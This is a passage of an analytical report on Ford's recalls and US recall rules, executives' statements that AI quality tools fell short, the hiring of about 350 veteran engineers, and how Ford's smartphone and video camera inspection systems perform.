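# Ford's defects, recalls and warranty costs, and its return to veteran quality engineers

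## How a vehicle defect is caught, and what happens when it is not

Ford Motor Company recalls more vehicles in the United States than any other carmaker. In June 2026 its executives said that Ford had come to rely on automated quality systems, some of them using artificial intelligence (AI), without getting the results it wanted. Over three years it had hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees, to help fix the problem, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*.

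A carmaker has several chances to find a defect between the first drawing and an owner's complaint. Whether an experienced engineer or a better camera could have prevented a particular recall depends on the earliest stage at which the fault could have been found.

### From design to road

In late 2025 Ford began using a new supplier for the electric motor that reclines the driver's seat in the Explorer and the Lincoln Aviator (Lincoln is Ford's luxury brand). When the seat moved to a saved position, the new motor could register the wrong seat position and keep reclining, with nobody in the driver's seat and possibly somebody behind it. Ford recalled 79,579 vehicles over the fault in July 2026, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026).

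Such a fault is cheapest to fix at the design review, a meeting where engineers look for ways a part could fail before it goes into production, because they only have to change a drawing. Somebody at the review has to ask what the seat does if the motor loses track of its position, and who might be sitting behind it. Ford's veteran engineers now run mandatory meetings to troubleshoot quality problems. TTNews quoted Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, as saying that they "hunt for failure points before a part ever reaches the plant floor".

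Experience should help a good deal in catching some defects at design review. In October 2026 Ford recalled 11,623 Lincoln hybrids in which an anti-rust oil can damage the protective coating on a circuit board in the transmission's parking module. The board then corrodes, and the vehicle can shift into neutral while moving, according to Daily Voice's *Ford Recalls 78K+ Pickup Trucks, Lincoln SUVs* (2026). An engineer who had seen that oil damage that coating before might have objected immediately. But reviewers cannot know that a tool in a plant will break months later, so they can only ask for a check that would detect it.

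The supplier then makes the part and tests it against an agreed specification. These tests catch dead motors and bad batches, but they do not reveal errors in the specification itself and are poor at finding faults that appear only in the complete vehicle. Ford traced the seat trouble to the combination of the new motor and one control strategy, so a motor tested alone could well have passed.

In the assembly plant, people and machines check parts and connections as the vehicle moves down the line. Ford also uses AI vision systems, which compare camera images of the line with what should be there. They can detect an unplugged connector or a missing bolt, but not a defect that isn't visible, such as a part that will crack after three years or a seat motor that misjudges its position.

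Physical tests on the assembly line can find faults that pictures don't show. In June 2026, assembly testing at Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant found tailgate support cables that could break under heavy loads, and investigators learned that a broken tool had left some of them badly secured. Ford still had to recall 30,123 pickups because trucks had left the plant before testing caught the fault.

Engineers test software separately, in simulation, on a bench and in trial vehicles, and find faults in the situations they have thought to set up. The Explorer's seat could malfunction after a remote unlock or remote start, or when someone approached with the key in a pocket, so a tester who only pressed the seat switches would probably have missed the fault.

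Intermittent faults are even harder to catch. In March 2026 Ford told its dealers about a fault in the trailer module, which a towed trailer's stop lamps, turn signals and electronic brakes depend on. The module may lose communication, but only when the vehicle starts, so a truck that starts correctly at the end of the assembly line can still fail at a later start. Ford's bulletin to dealers, *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026), put the number of affected US vehicles at 4,367,246.

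After a vehicle is sold, evidence of defects comes from owners. Their warranty claims, which are requests for free repair under Ford's guarantee, show what heat, salt and years of use do to a part. Plant tests can't fully reproduce these effects. There are often few reports to go on: Ford had 133 reports of reclining seats by late June 2026, about one for every 600 vehicles in the recall, and 15 US warranty claims for the Lincoln hybrids by late September.

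Ford's repair records become less complete as vehicles age. Its basic warranty on a new vehicle ends after three years or 36,000 miles (four years or 50,000 miles for a Lincoln), and if the owner then pays a local garage for a repair, Ford may never have a record of it. Ford also looks for faults in older models itself. Galhotra (2025) wrote in *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls* that the company's new standards reveal problems in earlier model years, some of which nobody had reported.

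### How a recall works

A recall is a campaign to repair vehicles that have a safety defect or breach a federal safety standard. The carmaker reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines a safety defect as a problem that creates an unreasonable safety risk and that a group of similarly designed or built vehicles may share. Steering parts that break suddenly qualify, but a dead radio, poor paint or high oil consumption does not, so recalls cover only part of what people mean by a car's quality.

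The manufacturer usually decides whether to recall a vehicle. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, it must notify the government, owners and dealers once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, can also order a recall, but only after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety. The manufacturer can then contest the order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof.

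NHTSA's staff screen complaints from owners, open an investigation if they suspect a trend, and obtain the manufacturer's data on crashes, warranty claims and parts sales. Investigations generally end within 12 months, often because the manufacturer has decided to conduct a recall. In 2025 the agency influenced only 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in the United States, but those covered 14.8 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

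Once a manufacturer has determined that a defect is a safety matter, it has five working days to send NHTSA a report, though some details may follow later. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the governing regulation, sets out the contents:

- the models and their build dates
- the maker of the faulty component, if it came from outside
- the number of vehicles, and the estimated percentage that actually have the defect
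- a description of the fault and its risk
- for a defect, a history of how the company reached its decision, with warranty claims and field reports
- the plan for a remedy

These reports are the best public evidence on Ford's defects, but Ford writes them. The duty to report also applies only to vehicles that have left the manufacturer's direct control. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) describes each recall as involving something that "eluded quality control processes". Faults that inspectors catch and correct inside the plant do not appear in the recall record, so it cannot be used to work out how many faults the checks stopped.

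The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires the manufacturer to remedy a defect without charge, by its choice of repair, replacement or refund. Owners lose the right to a free remedy once the vehicle is more than 15 years old. Ford sets aside money for this work when it sells a vehicle and recovers some of the cost from suppliers, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts.

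The manufacturer must send letters to owners within 60 days of the report, whether or not a repair is ready. Many owners never bring the vehicle in. For vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, NHTSA put the average completion rate at 65.8 percent.

### Counting recalls and counting vehicles

Each recall counts once in a tally, however many vehicles it covers. In December 2025 Ford filed a recall over a software error that potentially affected 87 hybrids, according to Fox Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (2025). It counts the same as the trailer-module recall, which covers 4.4 million vehicles.

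The number of recalls and the number of vehicles they cover can therefore move in opposite directions. Across the US industry, vehicle recalls rose from 894 in 2023 to 950 in 2024, while the vehicles covered fell from 34.8 million to 29.4 million. Ford has since recalled more vehicles with fewer recalls. In 2025 it issued 153 recalls covering nearly 13 million vehicles, according to Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026). By 9 November 2026 it had issued only 85 that year, covering more than 14.2 million vehicles, Daily Voice reported. A few very large recalls dominate such totals. Carscoops counted 61 recalls covering 13.5 million vehicles by 28 July, so the next 24 added only about 0.7 million.

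Failed repairs inflate both the number of recalls and the number of vehicles recalled. Ford discovered that a tool its dealers use to install software sometimes registered a vehicle as fixed without fixing it. One result was a new recall of 10,627 vehicles that had already been recalled in 2022 over trailer brakes, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Repeats Part of Trailer Brake Recall* (2025). These vehicles were counted again, though the new recall involved no new manufacturing defect. Accardi's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* linked about 40 of Ford's 2025 recalls to incomplete or unverifiable software fixes.

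Neither measure shows how many vehicles are faulty. A recall covers every vehicle that might have the defect, and the share that has it can be small.

### Why recalls lag behind production

A fault that develops with use appears only after the vehicle has been driven for some time, and then owners have to complain and engineers have to find the cause. *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford recalled more than 387,000 vehicles dating from 2012 to 2020 for a second time because earlier repairs had not worked. Improvements on the assembly line in 2025 could not have affected those vehicles. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator" for this reason and expects them to fall as newer vehicles reach the road, although he gave no date.

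Ford representative Levine said that vehicles from the 2021 model year and earlier, which Ford had engineered in 2019 or before, accounted for more than 90 percent of recall volume through the end of May. In Dealership Guy's *Ford highlights quality improvements, faster recall resolution, strong reliability gains*, he acknowledged that some recalls affect models from 2022 to 2026, but he traced those faults to engineering decisions from the earlier years as well.

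Dating a recall by the vehicle's design can make the defect look like an old problem even when Ford built some of the affected vehicles recently. The trailer-module recall covers trucks built from January 2020 to February 2026, a few weeks before the bulletin went to dealers. Until someone catches a mistake, Ford keeps building defective vehicles. The design date is therefore useful for judging the engineers, and the build date for judging the checks in the plant.

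Some recalls come quickly. Ford built the Explorers and Aviators with the faulty seat motor between 24 November 2025 and 27 June 2026 and recalled them by the end of July. A single year's recall total therefore includes both vehicles more than a decade old and vehicles a month old.

A rise in recalls may also mean that a company is looking harder for defects. Galhotra made this argument in July 2025, saying that Ford had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years and was testing many more critical systems until they failed. The argument is reasonable, though convenient for Ford, and the history in each recall report can partly test it by showing whether Ford's engineers or its customers noticed the problem first.

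### Five questions for each recall

A yearly total cannot show whether Ford's inspection has failed or improved. That takes the individual cases, with the same questions for each:

1. Where did the fault arise: in the design, at a supplier, on the assembly line, in software, or in an earlier repair?
2. When did Ford build the vehicles?
3. Who found the fault, and how?
4. Could a check on the assembly line have revealed it?
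5. What did it cost?

The reports to NHTSA generally give the build dates and describe the defect's discovery, usually with enough detail to identify its origin. They do not have to state the cost, and Ford's accounts mostly combine the costs of many campaigns into one figure.

The regulation does not require the manufacturer to say whether a check on the line could have revealed the fault, so readers usually have to infer this from the filing's description of the defect. A disconnected plug would show on the day of assembly, but corrosion that sets in months later would not. Some descriptions do not settle the question. A camera might have detected the badly secured tailgate cables if the flaw was on the outside, but not if it was inside a fitting. Even when a fault was visible, showing that an AI vision system missed it requires evidence that Ford was using such a system to inspect that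 part when the vehicle was built.

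## What Ford's executives said about AI and the veteran engineers

The idea that AI let defects through at Ford comes largely from one press call on 24 June 2026. J.D. Power, a market research company, was about to publish its Initial Quality Study, a yearly US survey of problems that owners report in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford had come first among mainstream brands, and Galhotra, the chief operating officer, and Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters how the company had improved. Jim Farley, the chief executive, gave his own explanation to Bloomberg TV.

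Most of the quotations in later coverage came from two reports of the call, one by Bloomberg, which TTNews reprinted, and one by the technology site The Verge. The executives were explaining a success, so they presented the trouble with AI as a mistake that Ford had already recognised and largely fixed.

### Three executives, different tools

Poon made the plainest admission. As TTNews quoted him, Ford had "mistakenly" thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had" would give it a high-quality product. A design requirement is a written statement of what a part must do or withstand, such as the load a tailgate cable has to hold. Software that works only from written requirements can check a design against them, but it will not warn of a danger that nobody has written down. If no requirement mentioned the anti-rust oil that damages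 a circuit board in the Lincoln hybrids, for example, such a tool would probably have passed the board. (Ford has not said that an AI tool reviewed it.)

In the published quotations, Poon does not explain how the tool used the requirements, such as whether it designed parts, checked engineers' drawings or planned tests. His wording is also slightly uncertain, because Torquecafe, citing The Verge, quotes him as saying "adjusting" the design requirements, which would mean that Ford had changed them. "Ingesting" fits better with his other remarks, which were about the information that Ford's AI tools learn from.

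Poon thought this information left out experience. AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it", he said, and Ford had paid too little attention to engineers who had seen many vehicles through from design to production. He still wanted the tools, but with the most experienced people training them. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, went further and wrote that the automated tools "amplified weak inputs rather than catching design flaws". That would mean AI had made Ford's designs worse. Poon's quoted words support only the weaker claim that AI did not make them as good as Ford expected.

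Galhotra said Ford "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. That term is broader than AI and could refer to a camera, a power tool that records whether a bolt is tight, or a program that searches warranty claims for patterns. Many such systems contain no AI, so his remark does not by itself show that AI failed.

It also seems to conflict with what he told investors eight months earlier. On an earnings call in October 2025, he said Ford was "deploying AI across the entire industrial system", including 900 AI-powered cameras to find quality problems at their source, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. The two statements are compatible if the systems that disappointed him were older than the cameras or of a different kind, but he did not say which systems he meant.

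Speaking about the assembly line, Farley told Bloomberg TV, "We have AI tools for vision systems," but he gave most of the credit to the "old-fashioned hard work of our team members" and their attention to small details. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, also quoted his claim that falling warranty and recall costs were saving Ford hundreds of millions of dollars. Farley treated the cameras as a useful aid, and his quoted remarks don't suggest that they had failed.

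Ford also runs AI-powered software tests, more than 100,000 of them according to Brogang, and counts them among the reasons for its improvement. "Ford's AI" therefore includes at least a design tool that fell short of expectations, as well as cameras and software tests that Ford is pleased with. A statement about one of them is poor evidence about the others.

None of the three executives said when Ford began to rely on AI. Poon came closest, with "over prior years." The timing matters because, by Ford's count, most of its recall volume comes from vehicles it engineered in 2019 or earlier, and a design tool adopted after that had no part in them. Ford would have to publish the date and a list of the parts the tool covered before anyone could connect the tool to a particular vehicle.

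### How many engineers, and where they came from

Ford has given two figures for the number of veteran engineers. Ford (2026) said roughly 300 in an article on its website on 25 June, while reporters on the press call reported 350. Accounts of where the engineers came from also differ, even between two statements from Ford. Ford gave one statement to Fortune, where Rogelberg works, and the other to the car site Motor1, where Rosenholtz added it to *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* on 2 July.

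| Account | Number | How Ford got them |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's article | roughly 300 | hired, for vehicle engineering |
| TTNews, on the press call | 350 | hired; many were former employees, others came from suppliers |
| Stan | 350 | rehired, newly hired or promoted |
| Ford's statement in Rogelberg | more than 350 | hired |
| Ford's statement in Rosenholtz | more than 350 | "internal promotions or new talent" |

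Both figures may be right. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* also places the 300 in the vehicle engineering division, so the larger number may include promotions, or specialists in other departments. Ford has not explained the difference.

Ford has also not said how many of the 350 engineers had worked for it before. Headlines about Ford "rehiring 350 engineers" are wrong, because some came from suppliers and others were existing employees whom Ford promoted. The promotions matter for Poon's explanation because a promotion mainly gives an engineer more power to use knowledge the company already had, while a returning employee or a specialist from a supplier may bring knowledge that Ford had lost or never had.

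The hiring took three years, so it began around the middle of 2023 and averaged about ten people a month. By October 2025, Ford had been recruiting veterans for about two years, so its AI announcement that month cannot have prompted the hiring. Ford may, however, have been using some of the cameras and other automated systems well before it told investors about them. Much of the coverage made the hiring look like a sudden retreat. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, described a company that announced a broad move to AI, ran into quality problems and then reversed course.

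The group is also small, so its influence depends on which decisions its members can stop. Ford had about 30,700 salaried employees in the United States at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *GM, Ford, and Stellantis have cut 20,000 white-collar jobs* (2026), and 350 people would be just over 1 percent of them.

### What the veteran engineers do

Bloomberg used the term "quality inspectors" in its headline for the people Ford rehired, and Bradley and Tom's Guide used it too. Inspectors check parts or vehicles after they are made, but the people Ford describes do most of their work earlier, running compulsory weekly design reviews before the drawings go to the factory.

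Ford calls the veteran engineers "internal auditors" and stresses that they have no daily production schedule to meet. That independence probably helps a good deal, because an engineer who has to get a new model into production by a certain date has a reason to accept a doubtful part. Ford has not said whether the veterans can block a design or only object to it.

They also train younger engineers and work on the AI tools. TTNews reported that they had "reprogrammed" the tools to head off problems, and Poon spoke of training the tools. Neither description is specific. The engineers might be giving the software records of old failures, correcting its wrong answers, or writing formal requirements for things they had known but never written down. Writing requirements would most directly address the mistake Poon described, because software can check a rule once an engineer has written it down.

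These engineers mostly work on designs, so they don't replace the cameras. Ford has kept adding cameras while hiring the engineers, and a company representative told Rogelberg that AI was very important to Ford's quality gains when it worked "in tandem with deep technical expertise".

Some writers suspect that the veterans' return is temporary. Rosenholtz concluded that Ford had brought people back "to train their own replacements", and Bradley wondered what would happen to them once their expertise was in the software. Farley gave some reason for this suspicion in July 2025, when he predicted that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States, according to The Next Web. But Ford has announced no end date for these jobs, and it describes engineers and AI working together, with the veterans teaching both the next generation of engineers and the software.

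### Did Ford dismiss engineers to make room for AI?

There is little evidence that Ford replaced engineers with AI, though many headlines said it did. Bradley and Tom's Guide both used the word "replaced", and Ziegler (2026) put the supposed layoffs in the title, *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*.

The claim that Ford let its experienced engineers go rests mainly on a remark by Poon that reporters paraphrased differently. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reports him saying that Ford "let go of" the engineers before their knowledge could train the AI. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026) says they retired or left, and Fox Business also wrote that they left. Stan noted that Poon was vague about the reasons. CBT News gives no direct quotation for its version, which looks like a loose paraphrase.

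Bradley cited Bloomberg for the claim that Ford had tried to replace engineers with AI. Bloomberg did not report that Ford dismissed anyone because of AI. Its article includes the remark that machines "couldn't replace experience", which is easy to misread as an account of layoffs.

Ford did cut many white-collar jobs in this period, and its US salaried workforce has shrunk by about 5,300 from its peak in 2020. In August 2022 it announced about 3,000 job cuts, including 2,000 full-time salaried positions, citing lower costs and the move from combustion engines to electric vehicles (Krisher, 2022, *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs*). In June 2023 it cut several hundred more jobs, most of them in engineering. According to Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023), Ford executives believed that its costs were $7 billion higher than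 its competitors', and Farley had said that much of the workforce lacked the right skills for battery-powered vehicles.

Those who left may well have included engineers with decades of experience with combustion vehicles. The June 2023 cuts came at about the time the three-year hiring effort began, so Ford may have been dismissing some experienced engineers while recruiting others. But Ford did not cite AI as a reason for either round of cuts.

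Companies do not always give their real reasons for layoffs, and some managers may have hoped that software would make up for the people they were losing. Showing that this was Ford's plan would take an internal document or testimony from a manager or dismissed engineer, and the reports that make the claim cite neither. Poon did admit that Ford let valuable knowledge leave the company and expected AI to produce good vehicles without it.

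At least one public database nevertheless contains the stronger version. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news about harm from AI. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) states as fact that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI and that 94 recalls resulted, although no executive made that connection.

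The entry draws on 11 articles. The software classified seven as accounts of an AI incident and four as background, and it classified two Bloomberg articles about the same events differently. The entry also includes fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, which has nothing to do with design reviews or factory inspection. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. The entry shows how the coverage treated several unrelated kinds of AI as a single system, but it is not evidence of what caused any recall.

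### Ford's other explanations

In late 2022, Farley told a group of retired Ford engineering executives that fixing Ford's quality problems would take several years because "we didn't lose it in just one or two years", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ford Admits It Faces Years of Trouble* (2022). This was long before anyone at the company publicly blamed AI for the problems.

Ford's article of 25 June 2026 begins its history with the pandemic, when teams had to adapt to remote work and factories to new rules, just as vehicles were coming to depend more on software. Other carmakers went through the same disruption, so even if this account is true, it does not explain why Ford has recalled more vehicles than they have. The article does not mention that Ford had trusted AI too much, or that AI was a cause of the trouble. AI vision systems appear in it only as an improvement that plant workers'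 suggestions helped to bring about.

Galhotra put much of the blame on Ford's organisation. According to CBT News, he said on the call that software, hardware, manufacturing and supply teams often worked in isolation. They discovered defects late and had to fix them under pressure. He wanted to replace this "find-and-fix" habit with prevention.

The explanation is plausible, because many faults arise where one team's work meets another's. Ford responded mainly by merging departments. In 2023 it put vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra. After Doug Field, who had led its electric-vehicle work, left the company, Ford added the electric-vehicle, digital and design teams in 2026 and named the combined group Product Creation and Industrialization, according to Quartz (2026).

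Merging departments has not prevented every fault of this kind. The mismatch between seat motor and control strategy in the Explorer and Aviator affected vehicles Ford built from November 2025, more than two years after the first merger and well into the hiring of veterans. One recall is not enough to show that the new system has failed, but closer cooperation and a good design review should catch this sort of defect.

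Ford says it has also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing over the past few years. It has not said who left or why. Jim Baumbick had led the quality team since late 2022. In late 2024, Ford decided to replace him in that role when he took over all vehicle programmes, according to Reuters' *Ford to change its quality leader as it chases lower warranty costs*.

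Farley was already optimistic at that point, telling reporters, "We now have everything in place to really see our quality turn." The next year, Ford issued a record number of recalls. Recalls lag behind production, so this does not prove him wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with similar assurances in 2026.

Ford's explanation also includes its work with suppliers. Its staff first went to suppliers' factories to find and fix problems. Ford now brings suppliers into design earlier, and it credits this with a 30 percent fall in "launch issues" in a year. It does not define a launch issue or say how many there were.

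Ford made all these changes over roughly the same three years, so the veteran engineers' contribution is hard to isolate. Galhotra placed them "at the heart" of the recovery. He was in a good position to judge, but he also runs the organisation that employs them, and the mistakes he and Poon described were mostly in the past. Ford could support the claim by publishing the number of faults the weekly reviews have found, with some examples, but it had not done so in its article or its statements to reporters that summer.

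### No executive named a defect that AI missed

In the quoted parts of the press call and in its statements up to early July 2026, Ford did not name a part, vehicle or recall in which an AI tool missed a defect. Poon admitted that an expectation about design had been wrong, and Galhotra, speaking of automated systems in general, admitted that the results had been disappointing.

CBT News reported that Ford's 900 cameras "missed defects that experienced engineers caught". It did not identify any of the defects or the plant they came from, or quote anyone at Ford about them. The claim may be an inference from the fact that Ford had both installed cameras and hired engineers. The cameras have surely missed some defects, as any inspection system does, but that doesn't show whether a missed defect ever led to a recall.

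Ford spoke favorably of the AI tool it described in most detail, which uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. The tool alerts a worker when something looks wrong.

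## The camera inspection systems in Ford's plants

Ford calls the smartphone tool its Mobile AI Vision System, or MAIVS. Since late 2024 it has also used AiTriz, which analyses live video instead of single photographs. In both systems, a camera is pointed at one spot on the line, and software checks the images for faults that engineers have trained it to recognise.

### From photograph to repair

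Jason Barger, who manages vision systems for Ford's factories, and Ed Neubecker, an automation specialist at IBM, explained MAIVS at a conference in Michigan in 2026. The phones run Maximo Visual Inspection, IBM's image-recognition software. WardsAuto (2026) described an inspection in roughly these steps:

1. The workstation identifies the vehicle and the version Ford is building.
2. The phone photographs the part, usually as the vehicle moves past.
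3. A trained model on the phone gives a pass or a fail.
4. After a fail, the operator corrects the fault, and a coach at the station clears the vehicle to move on.

The version matters because a part that is right for one vehicle can be wrong for the next. The Lincoln Nautilus, for example, has more than 300 configurations, according to Ford's page about its Hangzhou plant in China (Ford, 2026). Where the part is hard to see, a worker can photograph it by hand, or a robot can carry the camera inside the vehicle.

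Engineers train the model to tell good parts from bad using photographs of both, rather than writing rules for what a properly seated connector looks like. IBM labels the two groups "OK" and "NG", for "no good". At Hangzhou, engineers need 15 to 30 images and three and a half hours to train a model, and the phone then checks a part within two seconds.

Such a small set of training images may be enough for a part that always sits in the same place under the same lamps. But the set probably includes few examples of each defect, and a connector pushed almost all the way in looks much like one that is fully inserted. Poon was talking about engineering tools when he said that AI is only as good as its training information, but the same applies to the cameras.

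Ford logs each failure in its quality database so that staff can look for the cause before the same fault reaches more vehicles, and it can also stop the line. Barger said that pushing a loose connector into place takes one second at the station, but the repair can take several hours once the vehicle is complete, because workers may first have to remove the parts covering the connector. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding faults sooner. Ford might have found many of these faults at the end of the line anyway, so a fault caught by a camera would not necessarily have led to a recall.

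Walter LaPlante, a Ford engineering supervisor, led the team that created MAIVS and first tried it in Chicago. In Popular Science's *The father-son duo changing the world of automotive engineering at Ford*, his colleague Taylor Shelby said the team won a company award more for connecting the phones to the plant's existing systems than for the AI. Some accounts credit Ford with the technology and others credit IBM because the two companies divided the work.

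Ford said a MAIVS unit in China costs about 30,000 yuan, a fifth of the price of a conventional industrial vision system, and takes two weeks to install instead of four months. Plants can move the phones when a new problem appears. This makes it practical to check many more connections, but an outsider can't easily tell which parts a plant was checking on a given day.

Ford's two AI inspection systems, MAIVS and AiTriz, check, among other things, that workers have fitted the correct interior trim and fully connected the electrical plugs. With video, the software can follow a part continuously instead of depending on one well-timed photograph. AiTriz is named after Beatriz García Collado, who developed it in Spain, according to MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories*. It is much less common than MAIVS. MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven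 Precision* reported just over 30 inspection points for AiTriz and nearly 700 for MAIVS.

### Missed faults and false alarms

An inspection system can miss a fault by passing a bad part, or raise a false alarm by failing a good one. Image-recognition models generally produce a score, and engineers choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. A stricter setting catches more bad parts but also stops more good ones.

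The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Ford. Suppose a camera checks 100,000 connectors, of which 100 are loose.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Loose connectors caught | 95 | 99 |
| Loose connectors missed | 5 | 1 |
| Good connectors flagged by mistake | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 11 |

The strict setting misses fewer faults, but the operator has to answer about 1,100 alarms and finds nothing wrong in ten out of eleven. On a moving line, operators may start clearing alarms without checking properly, and a loose connector can then get through even though the camera flagged it.

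Inspection cameras can perform badly in poor conditions. Ford's page on China describes an electric motor line where glare from shiny copper pins interfered with the standard cameras, and only 50 percent of the motors passed inspection the first time. After engineers added red lighting, the figure rose to 98 percent. The motors had presumably not changed, so many of the earlier failures were probably false alarms.

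The same page lists MAIVS's accuracy as 99.9 percent on jobs such as checking the chassis and door trim. Faults are so rare that this figure reveals little about how well the system finds them. At Hangzhou, it had inspected 840,000 components and caught nearly 100 potential defects, or about one in 8,400. If there were no others, a system that passed every component would have been right more than 99.98 percent of the time. If MAIVS was wrong in 0.1 percent of those checks, it made about 840 mistakes, over eight times the number of defects it caught. Ford does not report how many of the mistakes were missed faults and how many were false alarms.

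The share of bad parts that the cameras miss would be a useful figure, but Ford has not published it for any plant. Ford could measure it by sending parts with known faults past the cameras. If it keeps the original photographs, it could also check them when faults are found later, at the end of the line or in warranty claims.

Barger told the Michigan conference that "defects could escape from the point of fit", meaning the station where a worker installs the part. WardsAuto took this as an admission that the system could be improved. But Barger blamed the speed and complexity of assembly, so he may have been describing the problem that Ford bought the cameras to solve. He gave no example of a defect that a camera had missed.

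In one documented case, a Ford inspection passed dangerous vehicles, but nothing links the case to AI. In late 2024 Ford held back vehicles that might have had a badly fitted plug at the rear of the engine, where oil could leak and catch fire. Two of them, at least one an F-150 pickup, passed an inspection of the plug, went to dealers and later caught fire, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V851* (2025). Ford did not tell the regulator whether a person or a machine inspected the plugs.

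### The results Ford has reported

The best evidence that the cameras work comes from the Van Dyke plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, which makes transmissions and electric motors. The plant was building some transmissions with a defective round rubber seal, known as a "squish tube", in the oil pumps that cool hybrid vehicles' motors.

In 2023 the plant averaged 35 such pumps a month, with a peak of 63 in June, according to Bend Bulletin's *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024). Ford installed MAIVS to check the seals in January 2024. The count fell from 26 in December to 17 in January and 13 in February, then reached zero in March and stayed there through the summer.

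A run of several months at zero, after a year averaging 35, is unlikely to be luck. But the cameras may not explain the whole drop, since the monthly count had already fallen from 63 to 26 before they arrived. The plant may have been correcting the cause at the same time, or the June figure may have been a temporary spike. Ford has not offered a comparison with a similar station that had no camera, which would help show how much the cameras contributed.

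Ford was also already rejecting these pumps, which is how it could count them. The change at Van Dyke was that bad pumps no longer got into transmissions. "That problem part can't be passed forward," said Hayley Garnham, the plant's quality manager. Catching the pumps earlier saves the plant from taking transmissions apart, but it does not show how many bad pumps, if any, had been reaching customers.

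The company-wide totals are much larger but less informative. By the 2026 conference, MAIVS had carried out 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 quality issues, or about one for every 375 inspections. Ford said a human worker "may have missed" these issues, but the only way to know is to have workers check the same parts without the camera. The 400,000 may also include false alarms.

The rate at Hangzhou was about one in 8,400, more than 20 times lower. Hangzhou might build better vehicles, check easier parts or miss more faults. Any of these could explain the low rate, so the number of flagged faults alone can't show that a plant's inspection is good.

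The inspection totals also seem inconsistent. Bend Bulletin reported more than 60 million inspections in 2023 alone, when Ford had perhaps 300 stations. By 2026 Ford had over 1,000, so a cumulative total of 150 million seems low. Ford may have changed how it counts an inspection, or the later figure may cover only North America, where WardsAuto reported that 17 plants had the system. The two totals are therefore a poor basis for calculating growth.

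Ford said in June 2026 that it had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants around the world, Rogelberg reports, up from the 900 that Galhotra had mentioned to investors in October 2025. Ford was therefore expanding camera inspection in the same months that its executives criticised its automated quality systems.

### More inspectors and more cameras at Kentucky Truck

Ford added both cameras and human inspectors at its Kentucky Truck Plant in Louisville for the launch of the redesigned 2025 Expedition, a large SUV. According to Weborg (2025), in *Built for America*, an article on Ford's website, the plant added 1,200 inspections, more than 200 inspectors and 72 technology tests. It also used six times as many AI inspection tools as at the previous Expedition launch. Weborg did not give the number of tools, so the total could still be small for a plant with 9,000 workers.

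(WardsAuto attached the same figures to the 2026 Expedition. Weborg's article, which Ford published as the first vehicles were reaching customers in April 2025, is clear that they belong to the 2025 model.)

Visitors to the plant that spring saw phones photographing passing Expeditions. Pickup Truck Talk's *Plant tour reveals Ford quality improving, work to be done* (2025) listed paint defects and unplugged wiring among the faults Ford wanted to find before the end of the line.

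People checked much of what a photograph could not capture. After its own tour, WardsAuto reported that inspectors worked through a 166-point checklist and tested the new two-part tailgate up to five times for smooth movement and alignment. One of 20 trained drivers then took each vehicle over a rough track and listened for squeaks and rattles.

Ford had done something similar at the plant for the 2023 launch of the Super Duty pickup. It added 300 quality inspectors, as well as engineers to trace the causes of defects and design new digital tools, Reuters reported. The chief engineer, Andrew Kernahan, said that Ford held back shipments until the trucks consistently met its targets, which took longer than planned. Bend Bulletin put the cost of the slower launch at about $1 billion.

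At Kentucky Truck, at least, Ford added inspectors and cameras at the same time rather than replacing inspectors with cameras, so nobody outside the company can tell how much either contributed. Neither could catch some faults. In June 2025, Ford recalled some of the new Expeditions because a supplier had made their passenger airbags incorrectly.

### An engine a day

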